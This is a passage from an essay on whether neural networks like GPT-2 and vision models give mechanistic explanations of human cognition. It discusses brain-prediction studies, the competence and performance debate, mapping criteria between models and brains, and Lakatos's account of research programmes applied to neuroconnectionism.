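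Researchers also know less about what the network should correspond to. Vision has a known series of areas, but a survey by Tremblay and Dick found that language neuroscientists don't agree on how to define Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two most famous language regions.

Other brain-prediction studies partly answer these objections. Caucheteux and others (2023), whose work Angius and colleagues describe, used brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories and gave GPT-2 the same stories. They fitted a linear map from GPT-2's activations to the brain activity. Adding information about upcoming words improved the map's predictions by 23% on average, with the largest gain from words about eight ahead. Frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than temporal ones, which suggests the kind of hierarchy that Suzuki and Sugawara find missing.

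But the researchers had to add the upcoming words themselves. GPT-2 learned to predict only the next word, and its activations evidently lacked something the brain keeps track of. The result may be a real discovery about people, but it is also evidence that GPT-2 works differently from them.

The relation between skill and brain activity looks more favourable. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) examined 36 language models and 594 image networks and found that more capable models corresponded better to brain recordings, with a strong relationship for language and a moderate one for vision. Yet more capable models can be worse at predicting reading times. Meeting one requirement can therefore make it harder to meet the other, and a model has to meet both. Suzuki and Sugawara's verdict on language holds up, but Höfling and colleagues' results weaken their contrast with vision, which they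 treat as meeting the standard.

Angius and colleagues also point out that the lobster robot's builders knew exactly what mechanism they had put into it, whereas nobody knows in advance what mechanism training has produced in GPT-2. They argue that researchers end up using each system, the network and the brain, to test hypotheses about the other, and call this co-simulation. A match between two systems that nobody understands can still suggest where to look for a mechanism, but it doesn't identify one in either.

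### Knowing a language and using it

Researchers also disagree about whether a network trained on what people say could ever learn the right mechanism for language. Chomsky and other generative linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, their knowledge of the grammar, from their performance, which also depends on memory, attention and slips of the tongue. Similarly, someone who has learned long multiplication knows a method that works for numbers of any length, but will probably get 4,729 × 386 wrong if they try it in their head. A network trained to predict their answers must learn to predict the mistakes too, and nothing in its training requires it to keep the method separate from the lapses that cause the mistakes.

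According to Millière, the philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if competence differs greatly from performance, a language model that learns to imitate performance may reveal little about competence. Finding out how the model does a task doesn't solve this problem, because people may do the task differently. Dupre accepts that a network could in principle acquire humanlike rules from performance alone, but thinks this would be surprising. He also accepts that networks can provide indirect evidence about which proposed competences a child could develop or a brain could implement. His argument therefore doesn't count against most experiments on learning.

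Suzuki and Sugawara list the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir among the critics who say that language models don't capture central properties of human language, such as compositionality, modularity and the distinction between competence and performance. This objection is serious on the mechanistic account, because if people have a grammar and a separate, limited memory, a network that uses one process for both has the wrong parts, even if its output is perfect. It fits the fact that a language model gives each sentence a single probability, which doesn't distinguish an ungrammatical sentence from a difficult one. The evidence on modularity is more mixed. Han and colleagues found that large models use largely different neurons for language and for reasoning, though this isn't the division between grammar and memory.

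One reply to Dupre is that many linguists, including Michael Tomasello and others who think grammar emerges from use, reject the starting assumption that competence is a small set of rules far removed from what people say. If they are right, performance is good evidence of competence, and a network trained on it could be informative about both. Millière adds that linguists posited a wide gap partly because they thought grammar could not be learned from examples. To the extent that networks weaken that belief, they also weaken the case for the gap. Some of that case remains, though, because people make mistakes that they can recognise and correct.

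Another reply is that a similar distinction may exist inside networks. Giulianelli and colleagues' network sometimes chose the wrong verb form, but chose the right one after a small correction to its activations. In such cases the network seems to have the ability but fails to apply it, much as a tired speaker might. In other networks, several circuits compete to determine the output, so the output can be wrong even when one of the circuits is correct. Millière regards these cases as the closest analogues to the linguists' distinction, not as instances of it. They answer the charge that every error in a network reveals a lack of competence, but not Dupre's objection, because a network's competence could be nothing like a person's.

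### How abstract can the match be?

A correspondence between two systems is informative only if the description is neither too coarse nor too fine. Any two systems with the same behaviour match under a coarse enough description, because both can be drawn as one box with an input and an output. A sufficiently detailed description would distinguish any two systems, even two people.

Cao and Yamins's requirement that a model must run rules out the coarsest descriptions. They discuss a seven-layer network that accurately imitates the electrical responses of a single brain cell. The cell doesn't contain seven subsystems in sequence, and nothing in it corresponds to the network's units. Both the network and the cell turn inputs into spikes, but that description can't be run because it doesn't specify how they do so. The network is therefore useful for prediction but isn't a mechanistic model of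 the cell.

A complex enough map between model and brain can also make a correspondence trivial, as Sutter and colleagues proved for causal abstraction. Thobani and colleagues suggest, as a principled limit, using the strictest set of maps that still predicts one individual from another as accurately as possible.

They tried several kinds of map. Matching units nearly one to one was too strict, because it often failed to match an area in one individual to the same area in another. In a simulated population of networks, a very flexible map blurred the differences between layers. The best map for these networks undid each unit's non-linear step, applied a linear map and then reapplied the non-linear step. A version of this also worked best in mice, though not in human brain scans, which may be too coarse to show the difference. Testing maps this way is better than choosing one by intuition,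 but Höfling and colleagues' results suggest that networks that aren't much like the brain can still pass a comparison that uses a map chosen this way.

How much detail a model needs also depends on what the researcher claims for it. Colaço, Craver and colleagues point out that nobody thinks a layer must have as many units as a brain area has neurons. A model has to be accurate only about the features the researcher attributes to the brain. A researcher may attribute the order of a network's layers to the visual system without attributing backpropagation to it. The network could then partly explain how adults recognise objects, but not how they learned to.

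A network that matches neurons may not give psychologists the explanation they want, either. It could predict the activity of every neuron in a shopper's brain, but researchers would still have to analyse it to learn which prices the shopper added first. Cao and Yamins warn that many abilities may have no simple algorithm whose steps make psychological sense. *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) challenges the idea that psychological models fit smoothly into mechanistic neuroscience, arguing that the two use different concepts and are tested by different experiments. If so, a network could explain something about thinking without matching the brain part by part, but its supporters would need another way to show that people think as it does.

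### Judging a programme instead of a network

Given how many networks have failed one test or another, a critic might conclude that the whole approach has been refuted. Doerig and colleagues argue that this misunderstands how science works. A theory T predicts an observation O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, so the logic of a failed test is:

If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁ through Aₙ together predict an observation O, and O does not occur, then either T or at least one of the assumptions is false.

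The philosopher Imre Lakatos described science as a set of research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members don't normally question and a belt of hypotheses that they test and replace. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, for example, astronomers looked for an unseen planet instead of giving up the laws. Doerig and colleagues apply Lakatos's idea to what they call neuroconnectionism. Its core is the idea that networks of simple units are a good language for theories of how the brain computes, and its belt includes particular architectures, training data, objectives and learning rules. When invisible changes to a picture fool an image network, Doerig and colleagues take this as a sign that the network lacks something that makes human vision robust, not as a refutation of the programme.

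This is reasonable advice to researchers, but it could also excuse any failure, as Guest and Martin complained. Lakatos answered this problem by distinguishing progressive programmes from degenerating ones. A progressive programme keeps producing new theoretical insights and new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, while a degenerating one mostly keeps confirming similar ideas. Scientists did eventually give up Newton's laws for general relativity, because changing the belt could not accommodate some of the evidence.

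Doerig and colleagues, most of whom work on perception, judge their programme to be highly progressive. To support that judgement, they would need predictions like that of Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who showed in 2019 that a network could predict how visual neurons respond to new kinds of image much better than traditional models could. Reports that another network reaches the same plateau on the same brain recordings look more like signs of what Lakatos called a degenerating programme. A progressive programme is a good reason to keep building networks, but it doesn't make any current network a how-actually explanation of human thought.
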